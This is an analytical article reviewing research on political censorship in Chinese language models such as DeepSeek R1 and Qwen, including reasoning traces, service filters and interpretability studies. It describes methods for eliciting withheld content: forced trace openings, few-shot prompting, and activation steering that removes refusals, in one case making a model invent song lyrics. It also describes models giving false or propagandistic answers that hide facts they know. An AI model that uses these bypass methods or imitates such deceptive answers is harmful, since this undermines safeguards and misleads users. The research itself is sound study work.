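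The language of the prompt does not explain the missing reasoning. When *R1dacted* translated its prompts, R1 censored 99.57 percent of them in Chinese, nearly always with an empty trace and a template-like answer. It censored 81.34 percent in Korean and 61.16 percent in Farsi. The English rate was 100 percent only because *R1dacted* had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English, so the figures exaggerate how much stricter R1 is in that language.

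The absence of empty traces is more likely due to how a service hosts the model. After the marker that opens a trace, R1's distilled models normally generate either one line break and then reason, or two line breaks and then close the trace immediately. Cyberey and Evans ended their input at the opening marker, so the model could do either. DeepSeek recommends also adding the first line break to ensure that the model reasons. If DeepSeek's own interface did this in early 2025, R1 could hardly have skipped its reasoning there, which would explain why Qiu and colleagues didn't find empty traces. Researchers also deliberately steer models by writing the first words of a trace, a method that Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* calls thought token forcing.

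A hidden line break might also explain the sharpest disagreement between the audits. Cyberey and Evans found empty traces on 60 to 75 percent of sensitive prompts in three distilled Qwen models, while *R1dacted* found almost none among the censored answers from the same three models. Some of the gap must come from the prompts, because one of Cyberey and Evans's collections consisted of questions that an older Qwen model had refused. They also counted every empty trace, whether or not the answer was censored. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, but a different input template would explain it. That is a guess, and until someone tests it, a rate of empty traces describes a model and its template together.

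The company that built the underlying model may matter too. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) left a distilled R1 built on Llama out of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1 itself. They suspect that training on top of an uncensored Llama model diluted the effect.

### Text that the service removes

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues directly measured what service filters remove. In March 2025 they asked the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Alibaba 80 questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They repeated each test five times and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to compare the text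 the browser received with the text it displayed.

Alibaba's Qwen service sent a complete and accurate answer to "Who is the leader of China?", naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 question versions at least once, Moonshot's Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14.

All five services could block a question before the model answered it or block the answer while it was arriving. Blocks on questions were very consistent, but only 29 of 349 blocks on answers recurred in all five runs, presumably because the filter reacted to wording that changed each time. DeepSeek mostly blocked answers, and the text it cut off was on average nearly as long as a normal answer. The tests covered chat models such as DeepSeek-V3 and did not examine R1's traces, but Keegan had already seen a trace disappear from DeepSeek's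 app.

Qiu and colleagues received nothing for twelve topics. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which is a message from the service, and the other eight came back blank. In some of these cases, the model may have written a trace that the service then discarded, so the twelve topics should not count as empty traces.

A stock phrase, however, does not prove that a filter was involved. Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 refusals on DeepSeek's service with exactly the same sentences that *R1dacted* quotes from R1, in which the model says it cannot answer and calls itself a helpful and harmless assistant. These refusals arrived as ordinary model output with no sign of blocking. When DeepSeek did block a question, no warning appeared on screen, and the researchers needed the traffic data to distinguish these blocks from the model's refusals.

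More recent work still has this problem. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested nineteen models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, attributes some failures to censorship by the provider rather than refusal by the model. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent was summarizing research on R1's censorship when its text stopped mid-sentence. It was followed by a line in Chinese suggesting a change of subject, and then an error message. This looks like a service filter, though the log is not conclusive.

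### Later models and the missing count

The updated R1-0528 censored far more in Chinese than the original R1. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined results from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, which put 50 sensitive questions to several models and used a language model to grade the answers. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 answered 52 percent of the questions completely, the original R1 answered 30 percent, and R1-0528 answered 2 percent (one question). In English, R1-0528 was relatively open, slightly more so than the original R1.

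Most of the new Chinese answers were evasions rather than outright refusals, and many consisted of official formulas. The evasion extended to topics other than China. When asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, R1-0528 wrote that China does not comment on American domestic affairs, but it answered in detail in English. The China Media Project links the change to growing official interest in DeepSeek, including its adoption by dozens of local governments, but the only evidence for that link is that the timing fits.

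SpeechMap graded only answers, so its results don't show whether R1-0528 skipped its reasoning before giving these formulas or reached them by reasoning. The pattern in the original R1 also doesn't predict how other developers' models behave. Casademunt and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote a reasoning trace even when they closed the trace in advance. Turning reasoning on or off did not significantly change the honesty of answers from the Qwen3 models they tested.

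Audits from the second half of 2026 measure political answers in more detail, but they also stop short of the trace:

- *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) records the reason a model gives for refusing, with "policy" as one of four options, but codes it from the response.
- *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) comes closest to counting legal citations. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 for how well it is grounded in China's Constitution. A bare mention of the Constitution earns a 1.
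- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones refused the same request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. In Chinese, the models shifted from refusing to deflecting, so a count of refusals alone would understate the restriction.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had a language model score political answers from six models for falsehood. It graded the final answer and not the reasoning.

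No audit published by early December 2026 appears to have counted how often traces cite a rule. Doing so would not be hard. Researchers would run a named version of a model from its downloaded weights, to avoid service filters, and publish the exact template. They would choose the questions before seeing any answers, include matching questions about other countries, and ask each one many times. Then they would sort every trace by whether it is empty, mentions only sensitivity, cites unnamed guidelines, states an official position or names a law, and grade the answer separately.

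That count has to include full and accurate answers as well as censored ones. Suppose 40 percent of a model's censored answers about China followed a rule-citing trace. The citation would be a useful warning of censorship if only 2 percent of the model's full answers followed one too, but not if 40 percent did, because rule-citing would then be equally common in both kinds of answer.

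## Experiments in which researchers write part of the text

When researchers write the first words of a chain of thought, the model continues much as it would from its own words. Researchers have used these openings to make models write about subjects they normally avoid and about the rules they supposedly follow.

When researchers write the opening of a chain of thought, they can shape what follows. If the opening mentions the model's rules, the continuation may still reveal something, but the mention itself doesn't show that the model would have brought up the rules on its own.

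### Facts and lists from R1

Can Rager, an independent researcher, and David Bau of Northeastern University published an early experiment of this kind on Bau Lab's website on 31 January 2025. They asked R1 what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests and wrote the first few words of its trace, in which it claimed to know the subject. R1 continued by describing students and workers who demanded reform, and then martial law, military force and casualties in the thousands. It added that the government still controls information about the protests.

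The opening contained none of these details, and anyone can check them against the historical record. This is good evidence that R1 had learned about the protests, even if it normally answered as if it had not.

Another of their openings was more leading. It was written as R1 recalling that its fine-tuning ruled out sensitive topics, and it stopped at the start of a numbered list of things not to mention. R1 filled in the 1989 protests, Falun Gong, "Uighur separatists", and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. The user's question was about Tiananmen Square, so it suggested the first topic and pointed R1 towards Chinese politics for the rest, although Rager and Bau wrote that they had not suggested any of these topics.

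When the question and opening were in Chinese, R1 listed five kinds of misconduct, involving the government, the Communist Party, and official policies or laws, among other things. The list named no events or movements. R1 probably composed each list as it went, since a model reciting one stored list would be unlikely to change it so much between languages. Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet fully understand how the lists were causally connected to the model's behaviour.

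The post identifies the model only as "DeepSeek R1". The China Media Project wrote that it was R1-0528, but that update came out about four months after the post. The follow-up paper tested R1-70B, a distilled model that is built on Llama and censors less than the full R1.

### Checking the lists against refusals

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested whether a model really refuses to help with the topics it lists as forbidden. Their program starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", so the first question no longer points to China. It forces the model to begin with words that lead into a list of forbidden topics, removes duplicates, and then asks the model for help with each topic six times. A topic counts as forbidden only if the model refuses at least three times. The program then uses each confirmed topic to search for more.

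The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety training data is public, so they could compare the results with what its developers had trained it to refuse. The program found 31 of 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. Forced lists can therefore recover trained refusals, at least in that model.

R1-70B's lists included content that violates Chinese laws and regulations, and anything that could damage China's image and interests, which is close to the wording of Article 4. They also included medical advice, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and "chicken soup" stories, a Chinese term for sentimental inspirational writing. The refusal test is the only way to tell which items are real restrictions.

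Tested with the same method, Llama-3.3-70B, on which DeepSeek built R1-70B, refused many requests involving crime or abuse but not the Chinese political topics that R1-70B refused. The political restrictions must have come from DeepSeek's further training. This also makes it unlikely that just any model would list Chinese politics when prompted for forbidden topics.

R1-70B may still have learned that it was a Chinese model and inferred what such a model would avoid. The refusal test confirms that it avoids the topics, but not that it does so because of a remembered rule.

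Even small changes to a model can alter the result. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained a version of R1-70B to remove the censorship. An 8-bit copy of the retrained model, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy did not. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy produced an empty trace and a refusal, while the full-precision copy reasoned about the subject and answered.

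### Forcing the trace to be empty

Most of R1's censored answers follow an empty trace, so Rager and colleagues tested whether skipping the reasoning causes the refusal. They forced an empty trace on 100 everyday questions, such as how to change a flat tyre or make chocolate chip cookies, and R1 refused only three. An empty trace is therefore not enough by itself to make the model refuse, and the subject of the question must matter too. The test doesn't show how R1 would respond to a borderline political question after an empty trace.

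The researchers nevertheless concluded that an empty trace makes refusal more likely, even for harmless questions. They compared the model's scores for two possible first words of the answer, "Sorry" and "Okay". These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The measure was:

S = (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", with an empty trace) ÷ (the same difference, with a normal trace)

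S averaged 3.43, and the researchers read any value above 1 as an increased tendency to refuse. That holds only if "Sorry" had the higher score to begin with. S is 3.43 whether the difference went from 1 to 3.43, which puts "Sorry" further ahead of "Okay", or from −1 to −3.43, which puts it further behind. The count of three refusals is easier to interpret.

### Qwen3's instructions about China

In February 2026, Alex Colville of the China Media Project used a forced opening when asking Alibaba's Qwen3 "What is China's international reputation?", a question few people outside China would consider sensitive. The opening had the model recall its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and begin a list of things to do in every answer.

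Qwen3 listed five instructions: keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, avoid anything negative or critical, use specific examples, and answer in English. Its answer praised China's work on climate change and its Belt and Road investment programme, and included nothing negative. Colville repeated the test several times and got the same list.

Colville describes these as instructions that the model applied to itself. However, the opening already included the claim that Qwen3 was trained on what to say about China, so the model only had to supply the details. A model with no such instructions would still have had to write something after "1:". Neither the repeated list nor the favourable answer shows that Qwen3 had such instructions, because a very likely continuation would also recur, and the list was already part of the text that Qwen3 was continuing when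 it gave the answer.

Some of the list looks improvised. The instruction to answer in English must come from the language of the question. The list also changed when Colville asked about China's reputation for human rights, even though the opening was about what to do in *every* answer. Qwen3's new list included starting with the facts, avoiding references to Western countries or their standards, and emphasizing China's efforts and results. A fixed set of instructions should not vary with the question, although a general trained tendency to defend China could produce both lists.

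Colville then replaced China with the United States, Kenya and Belgium. For all three, Qwen3 listed neutrality and objectivity instead of positivity, and on human rights it called for both positives and negatives. This answers the simplest objection, that such an opening would lead to a demand for praise whatever the country, and shows that Qwen3 had learned something specific to China.

Qwen3 might have learned to praise China, or it might have learned from the text it was trained on that Chinese AI models have to. Many articles say this about Chinese models, and presumably none say that models have to praise Belgium. Russia or Saudi Arabia would have been a better comparison than Belgium, because their governments are also known for controlling the press. Giving an American model the same opening about China would be better still. If the American model also listed praise, Qwen3's list would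 be weak evidence about whether Qwen3 was trained to praise China. Colville reports neither comparison and notes that the method is still being tested.

The article also overstates a difference among the other three countries. Colville suggests that the American list leaves room for criticism of the United States because, unlike the lists for Kenya and Belgium, it did not include avoiding political or sensitive topics. But it did include avoiding phrases that "might be interpreted as political statements", which is much the same thing.

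Other researchers have varied the country in a request without telling the model that it has rules to follow. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests in matched sets that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third the invented Kingsport and Fairhaven. Chinese-developed models refused the Chinese version more often, and the difference cannot be due to the task, which was the same in every version. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired questions about China with Western parallels, such as Tiananmen Square with the 1970 Kent State shootings. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the question about China.

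These results, obtained without leading text, support Colville's broader point that some Chinese models treat China differently. They don't show that a model consults a list of instructions when it answers.

### Truthful examples before the question

Casademunt and colleagues also added text before the model's answer, but their text made no claim about the model's rules. They wanted to know whether censored models could be made to state facts they had learned but usually withheld.

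The researchers first had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of twelve subjects, including Falun Gong, Taiwan and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for falsehoods to 100 for accuracy, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested the methods on the other 90. This selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answers falsely over those it refuses, so the results don't show how often the model generally misleads people about China.

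For the main tests, another model rated each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. Qwen3-32B averaged 42.8 with reasoning off and 42.1 with it on. In each setting, 36.6 percent of its answers contradicted at least one established fact. Qwen3-32B could evidently give false answers without writing a trace or citing a rule in one, and writing a trace did not make it more honest overall.

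The words of a trace may still matter in some models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in a small distilled version of R1 by changing its internal activity. They succeeded in 39 percent of cases with the trace kept and 70 percent with it removed, which suggests that the text helped sustain the refusals.

R1-0528 scored only 15.3 for honesty on the 90 questions. Casademunt and colleagues had chosen questions likely to draw false answers, and their score also penalized omissions, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict SpeechMap's finding that the model was relatively open in English. Before each question, they then placed 16 exchanges in which the model had correctly answered unrelated factual questions. R1-0528's score rose to 76.9, and its refusals fell from 16.1 to 7.0 percent. The exchanges contained nothing about the censored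 subjects, so the model must have learned the facts about those subjects in training.

When asked in this test about China's removal of presidential term limits in 2018, R1-0528 wrote that this was "a politically sensitive topic that requires careful handling". It added that the user had asked about everything from astrology to politics and seemed curious. It then wrote that it would give the official justification, followed by the critics' concerns. Its answer followed this plan and included the criticisms that Xi Jinping was returning China to strongman rule and that the legislature's vote was a rubber stamp.

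Another trace described protests over Tibetan-language education as sensitive, but the answer still covered arrests and the imprisonment of the activist Tashi Wangchuk. R1-0528 therefore does not always withhold the facts when its trace identifies a subject as sensitive.

The remarks in R1-0528's traces about the user seeming curious may not be what made its answers more open, though the traces read that way. Qwen3-32B's honesty also rose with earlier examples, from 42.8 to 66.1, when reasoning was turned off and it could not have written such a remark.

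The truthfulness of the examples may not have mattered much either. Ordinary chat exchanges also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, and the benefit of truthful ones shrank when the researchers used 32 examples instead of 16. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models' censorship training may weaken in longer conversations.

### Knowing a rule and being moved by it

A chain of thought that cites a rule shows that the model can state the rule or recognize cases that fall under it. It does not show that the rule changed the model's answer, though readers often take it as proof of that.

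R1-0528 can describe Chinese censorship as an outsider would. Casademunt and colleagues had it continue a document rather than answer in a chat. The document contained a question, a stock evasion from a "censored Chinese AI", and a comment that a more objective AI would have answered differently. When the question was about Falun Gong detainees, R1-0528 described reports of torture and forced labour, then wrote that "Chinese censorship laws require AI systems to avoid discussing politically sensitive topics".

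It also made up examples about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, each with an official-sounding reply and a franker one. For Tiananmen Square, the fictional Chinese AI refused in almost the same words that *R1dacted* recorded from the original R1.

This text was leading too. The document had already described the AI as censored and its reply as Party-approved, and the stock evasion mentioned "potentially illegal" information, which may be why R1-0528 brought up the law. An American model that had read about Chinese censorship might have continued the document in a similar way. R1-0528 was also imprecise about the law, which applies to providers, not AI systems.

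Even so, the continuation shows that R1-0528 can describe roughly what Chinese models avoid, how they avoid it and what they leave out. It still wrote the facts down, and its honesty score was 82.6 with this document in place of a chat. If it avoided these subjects in chats because it treated the words as illegal under Chinese law, it should have avoided them in a made-up document too, so the restriction seems to depend on its role as a chat assistant. This is not decisive, because a model may have learned to apply a rule in only one setting, just as people follow rules at work that they ignore at home.

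How a question is framed can also affect whether a model reports falsehoods that it can detect in its own answers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking identified 95.5 percent of its untruthful answers as deceptive when the researchers presented them as another model's work. When they asked it directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it said so for only 20.5 percent of its untruthful answers, and wrongly said so for 51.6 percent of its truthful ones. Qwen3-32B was more consistent, identifying 80.9 percent of its untruthful answers when they were attributed to another model and 77.6 percent when asked about them directly.

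Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with political requests. They asked four Chinese-developed models to judge whether a request would help people organize collective action, which research identifies as a main target of Chinese censorship. The models could tell organizing from mere criticism, but when asked to help, they also refused some requests that involved only criticism, which a rule against organizing would not require.

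Rager and colleagues point out that their program finds only restrictions that the model can put into words, and that a model might always refuse a subject without having learned to describe it as forbidden. Counting the traces that cite rules would also miss such refusals.

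## What happens inside the network when a model cites Chinese law

The clearest rule-citing traces found so far come from Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a good home computer. In May 2026, a researcher who posts on Hacker News as s314 published a blog study of how the model handles political questions. Besides collecting traces, s314 examined the network's internal activity, including its state just before a trace begins. This makes it possible to look for the origins of a refusal before the model writes anything about the law.

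### The routine in the Tiananmen traces

s314 collected one trace for each of eight prompts about Tiananmen. The traces ran to about 230 tokens, and 89 percent of their text was in Chinese. Five steps recurred:

1. The question concerns a sensitive event.
2. The model has a duty to comply with Chinese law.
3. Answering would create a compliance risk.
4. The reply should turn to positive topics.
5. The model can offer help with something else.

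The second step identifies an authority, unlike R1's remarks about "guidelines", but it is still vague about the rule. Only one of the eight traces named statutes.

None of the five steps checks whether the law applies. A lawyer would ask who provided the service, where it was offered, and whether a question about history counts as incitement. The routine goes straight from the subject to the duty, which looks more like a script learned from sample answers than a rule applied to a case. A script can still affect what the model does, just as a checklist affects what people do even when they don't think about the reasons behind it.

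s314 compared these traces with others on different Chinese political topics, on harmful requests and on political events abroad. The harmful requests are an important control, because R1 cited its "guidelines" when it refused to write a bullying message, and Qwen3.5-9B might have used legal language for every refusal. The foreign events help to separate China from politics in general. The groups did not all produce the same reasoning, and s314 also describes "a different trained template: denial or propaganda". Qwen3.5-9B therefore seems to have more than one learned way of handling Chinese politics, and only some of its censored answers need involve the legal routine.

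The routine probably came from the training that turned the model into an assistant. A reader in the Hacker News discussion quoted a passage from the study about Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the version before that training. The base model gave accurate, "Western-framed" answers about Tiananmen, the Tank Man and Falun Gong when it continued a text, so it had evidently already learned the facts. But the format may explain part of the contrast, because R1-0528 also wrote censored facts more freely when it continued a document.

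Eight traces are too few for reliable percentages. Even if all eight had followed the routine, and the prompts were a random sample of questions about Tiananmen, up to 31 percent of such traces could still lack the routine, at the 95 percent confidence level. One of the eight traces named statutes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 53 percent.

Collecting one trace per prompt is another problem, because the model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. In FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA*, the documentation for a hobbyist's modification of a larger Qwen model, the developer warns that the same prompt can produce a whitewash, a refusal or the truth. This happened even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring next token and should give the same output each time. The developer took five samples per question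 and still could not tell whether a drop from 1.00 to 0.60 on a question about the Xinjiang camps was due to chance.

That is one hobbyist's experience with a different model. But Casademunt and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, and occasionally gave correct ones. Running each of s314's prompts again might have produced a different trace.

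### Finding a direction and testing it

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model similar in size to Qwen3.5-9B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A direction is a pattern of changes across that list, where some numbers go up and others go down in fixed proportions.

A common way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers write two sets of questions, one politically sensitive and one ordinary, and run the model on both. They record the activations at the same point each time, such as the last token before the trace begins. Then they subtract one average from the other:

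direction = average for sensitive questions − average for ordinary questions

Suppose a network's activations were a list of only two numbers. If sensitive questions averaged (5, 2) and ordinary ones (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs. To score a new question, researchers multiply its activations by the direction, number by number, and add the results. A question with activations (4, 3) would score 16, and one with (1, 3) would score 4. If new sensitive questions reliably score higher than new ordinary ones, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds.

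With 4,096 numbers and a few dozen questions, some direction will nearly always split any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned at random. So researchers have to test the direction on questions they did not use to find it, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to see what accuracy to expect by chance.

A direction that passes may still represent something uninteresting. For example, one that separates Tiananmen from gardening could represent history, cities, China or crowds, so it would be premature to call it "knowledge that the topic is forbidden".

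Steering tests whether the direction affects the output. Researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction from the model's activations while it generates text. In the two-number example, subtracting (4, 0) from (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), so the later layers receive activations more like those for an ordinary question. If the answer then changes, the direction can influence it. A large enough change in almost any direction will damage the text, so researchers also need to check that the output remains coherent and that unrelated answers stay the same.

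### Signals before the first word

s314's main result combines both kinds of test. The classes of question could already be told apart in the activations of Qwen3.5-9B before the first word of the trace, and steering the same signals changed the final answer.

Before the trace begins, the model has processed the question but written nothing about compliance, so the legal reasoning can't have produced the difference between the classes. But a competent model would probably register the subject of a question by the time it finished reading it. The steering result is more informative because it shows that the signals help determine the answer.

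s314 wrote in a reply to a reader on Hacker News that researchers use steering "to prove that your model is correct", meaning their account of how the network works, and that there are better ways to remove censorship. "Prove" is too strong, because successful steering shows that a signal can change the answer but doesn't show how.

The route matters for another of s314's claims, that the legal routine is not an after-the-fact rationalisation. The claim is true in the sense that the model writes the routine before the answer. But if the early signal has already determined that the model will refuse, the lines about Chinese law could still be there only to justify that outcome. In that case, one would expect the signal to be present before the trace begins, as it is.

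We would also expect this if the signal triggered the legal routine, which then led to the refusal. Steering that continues while the model writes its trace can't distinguish these possibilities, because it may change the trace and the answer together. Either way, the timing of the signal doesn't support s314's claim. A similar signal may determine whether the model writes a trace at all, since Cyberey and Evans found a direction that controls whether distilled R1 models skip their reasoning.

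The claim's wording also calls for caution. When readers complained that the post sounded machine-written, s314 explained on Hacker News that they had used several prompts to turn the raw experimental results into a blog post, then checked the text against the outputs. One reader complained that the post overdramatized and overemphasized things. AI help with the writing is no reason to doubt the counts, but the study's numbers deserve more weight than its emphatic descriptions of what they mean.

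### Kosovo and Catalonia

Qwen3.5-9B's restrictions on Chinese politics also extended to questions about Kosovo and Catalonia. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Catalonia's government held an independence referendum in 2017 that Spain's courts had ruled illegal. Neither has any legal connection with China. The Interim Measures ban content that incites separatism, but it is hard to see how a question about Catalonia would incite separatism in China.

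The most likely explanation is that the model learned about secession from examples concerning Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. A signal learned from those examples would partly reflect secession in general, so Kosovo and Catalonia would be similar enough to activate it.

However, China also refuses to recognize Kosovo and supports Spain's territorial unity, so the model could have learned Beijing's foreign policy from Chinese text, or could even be serving the state's wider interests. South Sudan would be a good test because it seceded from Sudan in 2011 and China recognized it at once. If the model avoided South Sudan too, the resemblance between topics would be the better explanation.

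Under any of these explanations, the text of the law has little influence on which questions are affected. For example, a model that applied the Measures as written would be able to discuss Catalonia.

### Comparing a Chinese model with an American one

s314 looked for signals that separate known classes of question. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had used a method that needs no such classes. It compares the activations of two models on the same text and searches for patterns that only one of them has.

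The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable kind of text, such as computer error messages or descriptions of hiking trails.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a strength, *f*, which is the same for both models, and a direction in each of them, *d*(A) and *d*(B):

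activations of model A ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(A) + *f*₂*d*₂(A) + …

activations of model B ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(B) + *f*₂*d*₂(B) + …

If a feature's direction in model B is zero, the feature belongs to model A alone. Standard crosscoders almost never produce such features, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 percent of the dictionary's 131,072 features for each model, about 6,550 apiece, and left the other 90 percent shared.

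They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, using equal amounts of web text and chat. Different models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" might be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. A program therefore matched stretches of text between the two models and took each model's activations at the end of each stretch.

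One comparison paired Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There were thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so the language model Claude Opus 4.1 described each one from the ten passages that activated it most strongly and flagged those that seemed important. It flagged 251 of the features exclusive to Qwen, most of them about topics such as violence, hacking and sex. Among the others, the researchers found one that they named "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. They were already looking for such a feature because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues.

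### Thirty questions about China

To test the feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen3-8B on 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and press freedom. They tried steering strengths from −4 to 4 in half steps, where 1 was the highest activation they had seen in the training text. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 was open discussion, 3 was a smooth refusal and 5 was obvious propaganda.

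Turning the feature up raised the average rating, and turning it down lowered it, while the answers stayed coherent. When the researchers translated the feature into Llama's activations, steering with it had almost no effect.

The answers about 4 June 1989 show the change. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that it could not provide information on the topic. Steering at −1.5 produced a description of largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and civilian casualties. Steering at +2.0 produced a defence of the government's actions as aimed at stability and national unity, along with a call to respect "the principles of the Chinese Constitution", though nobody had asked about the constitution. The appeal to law seems to have come with a general official style, and legal phrases could plausibly get into a trace the same way.

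The ratings put refusal and propaganda on a single scale, so an average of 3 could mean that every answer was a refusal, or that half were frank and half were propaganda. The researchers also did not rate the accuracy of these answers, although they did in a parallel test of Llama on American exceptionalism. A lower score means an answer was less favourable to the Chinese government, but not necessarily more truthful.

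A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but DeepSeek built that model from the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two are closely related. The feature could come from Alibaba's original training data, from the R1-0528 outputs that DeepSeek added, or from both.

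They also write that turning the feature down removes censorship, but some of the DeepSeek model's answers only partly support this. Without steering, its answer about the Uyghurs praised development and equal rights in Xinjiang. With steering at −2.0, the answer mentioned discrimination and criticism of the government's policies but also blamed "the influence of extremist ideologies" for threatening Uyghur culture.

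Jiralerspong and Bricken print answers but no traces from the two Chinese-built models, so their examples don't show whether the feature makes a model cite the law while reasoning. They do print some traces from GPT-OSS-20B, an American reasoning model, but these contain a different kind of rule. Asked for a few lines of a Taylor Swift song, the model wrote "According to policy, we must refuse", and refused. The researchers found a feature that controls this behaviour. When they turned it far down, the model stopped refusing and made up some lyrics.

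With the same feature turned up slightly, GPT-OSS-20B raised copyright in its trace even when asked how photosynthesis works. It considered whether the explanation was "presumably copyrighted text", concluded that it could comply, and gave an ordinary answer. In another test, steering made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Changing one feature can therefore put a rule into a trace with or without a refusal, and Chinese models are not the only ones that cite rules. A similar test on Qwen3.5-9B, with the traces printed in full, would be valuable.

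### What the label "alignment" adds

The researchers named the feature "CCP alignment" because of how it changed Qwen3-8B's answers when they turned it up. The name suggests that the model has an internal loyalty to the Party. Claude described the same feature much more plainly, as terms about human rights in China, dissent, and the "persecution of activists and religious groups". The government's critics use these terms at least as much as the government does.

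Both descriptions may be right. A network could have a feature that becomes active when a conversation approaches Chinese dissent and that makes official-sounding language more likely. That feature could work as a learned link between a subject and a style, and needn't represent the government as an agent whose wishes the model should satisfy.

The label also covers slightly different features. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the training with different settings and random starting points, and report finding the feature every time. But in one run its description was about communist governments in China and North Korea, and in another it was about authoritarian governments and censorship more broadly. The feature in the main run seems specific to China, since turning it up on controversial questions about other countries made Qwen3-8B start writing about the Communist Party. It may represent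 the Party's wishes, or only language associated with the Party.

The feature's exclusivity to Qwen doesn't mean much either. It got the top score for exclusivity, but so did a Qwen feature for the phrase "building material" and a Llama feature for hiking trails. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that Llama may have the same concept in a different internal form, and they make no claim about whether the features come from deliberate training or from accidents of the data.

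The steered answers may not be evidence of allegiance, even when they sound like it. When the researchers turned up a separate feature for Hong Kong and asked Qwen3-8B what was on its mind, it called itself "loyal to the country and the people". With a feature for Taiwan at three times its highest natural strength, it wrote, "I am a Chinese AI model, and I represent the Chinese government", but went on to conclude, "I am the only legitimate government of China". Llama, steered with a feature for islands and asked the same question, wrote, "I am a floating island resort".

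## Whether the cited rule causes the refusal

When Qwen3.5-9B writes that it has a duty to comply with Chinese law and then declines to discuss Tiananmen Square, most readers will conclude that the law caused the refusal. Whether they are right depends partly on why the model wrote the sentence about the law. A developer may have trained the model to recite rules, an operator may have put them in the system prompt, or the model may have learned how a Chinese chatbot is expected to talk.

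### Where the legal language could come from

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-documented way to make a model cite rules in its reasoning, which the American company used to train its o-series models, starting with o1. Engineers first train a model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant part of a written safety policy in the system prompt, give the model a request, and collect the trace and the answer. The trace discusses the policy because the policy is in the input. Next, the engineers delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, trace and answer, so it learns to reason as if the policy were still there. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can read the policy.

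In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1 in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", concludes that the request seeks help with wrongdoing, and decides to refuse. Someone who didn't know about the training might think that o1 had looked up the policy.

Chinese researchers used a similar method on R1 in *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025). They gave R1 harmful requests and told it to look for anything "clearly violating rules or legislation" while thinking, and then refuse. They kept about 15,000 responses in which R1 refused and trained its distilled models on them. After training, the 32B model fully refused 81 percent of a set of unsafe prompts, up from 26.5 percent, and 18.8 percent of safe prompts, up from 4.8 percent. This kind of training uses many examples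 in which thoughts about legality come just before an apology.

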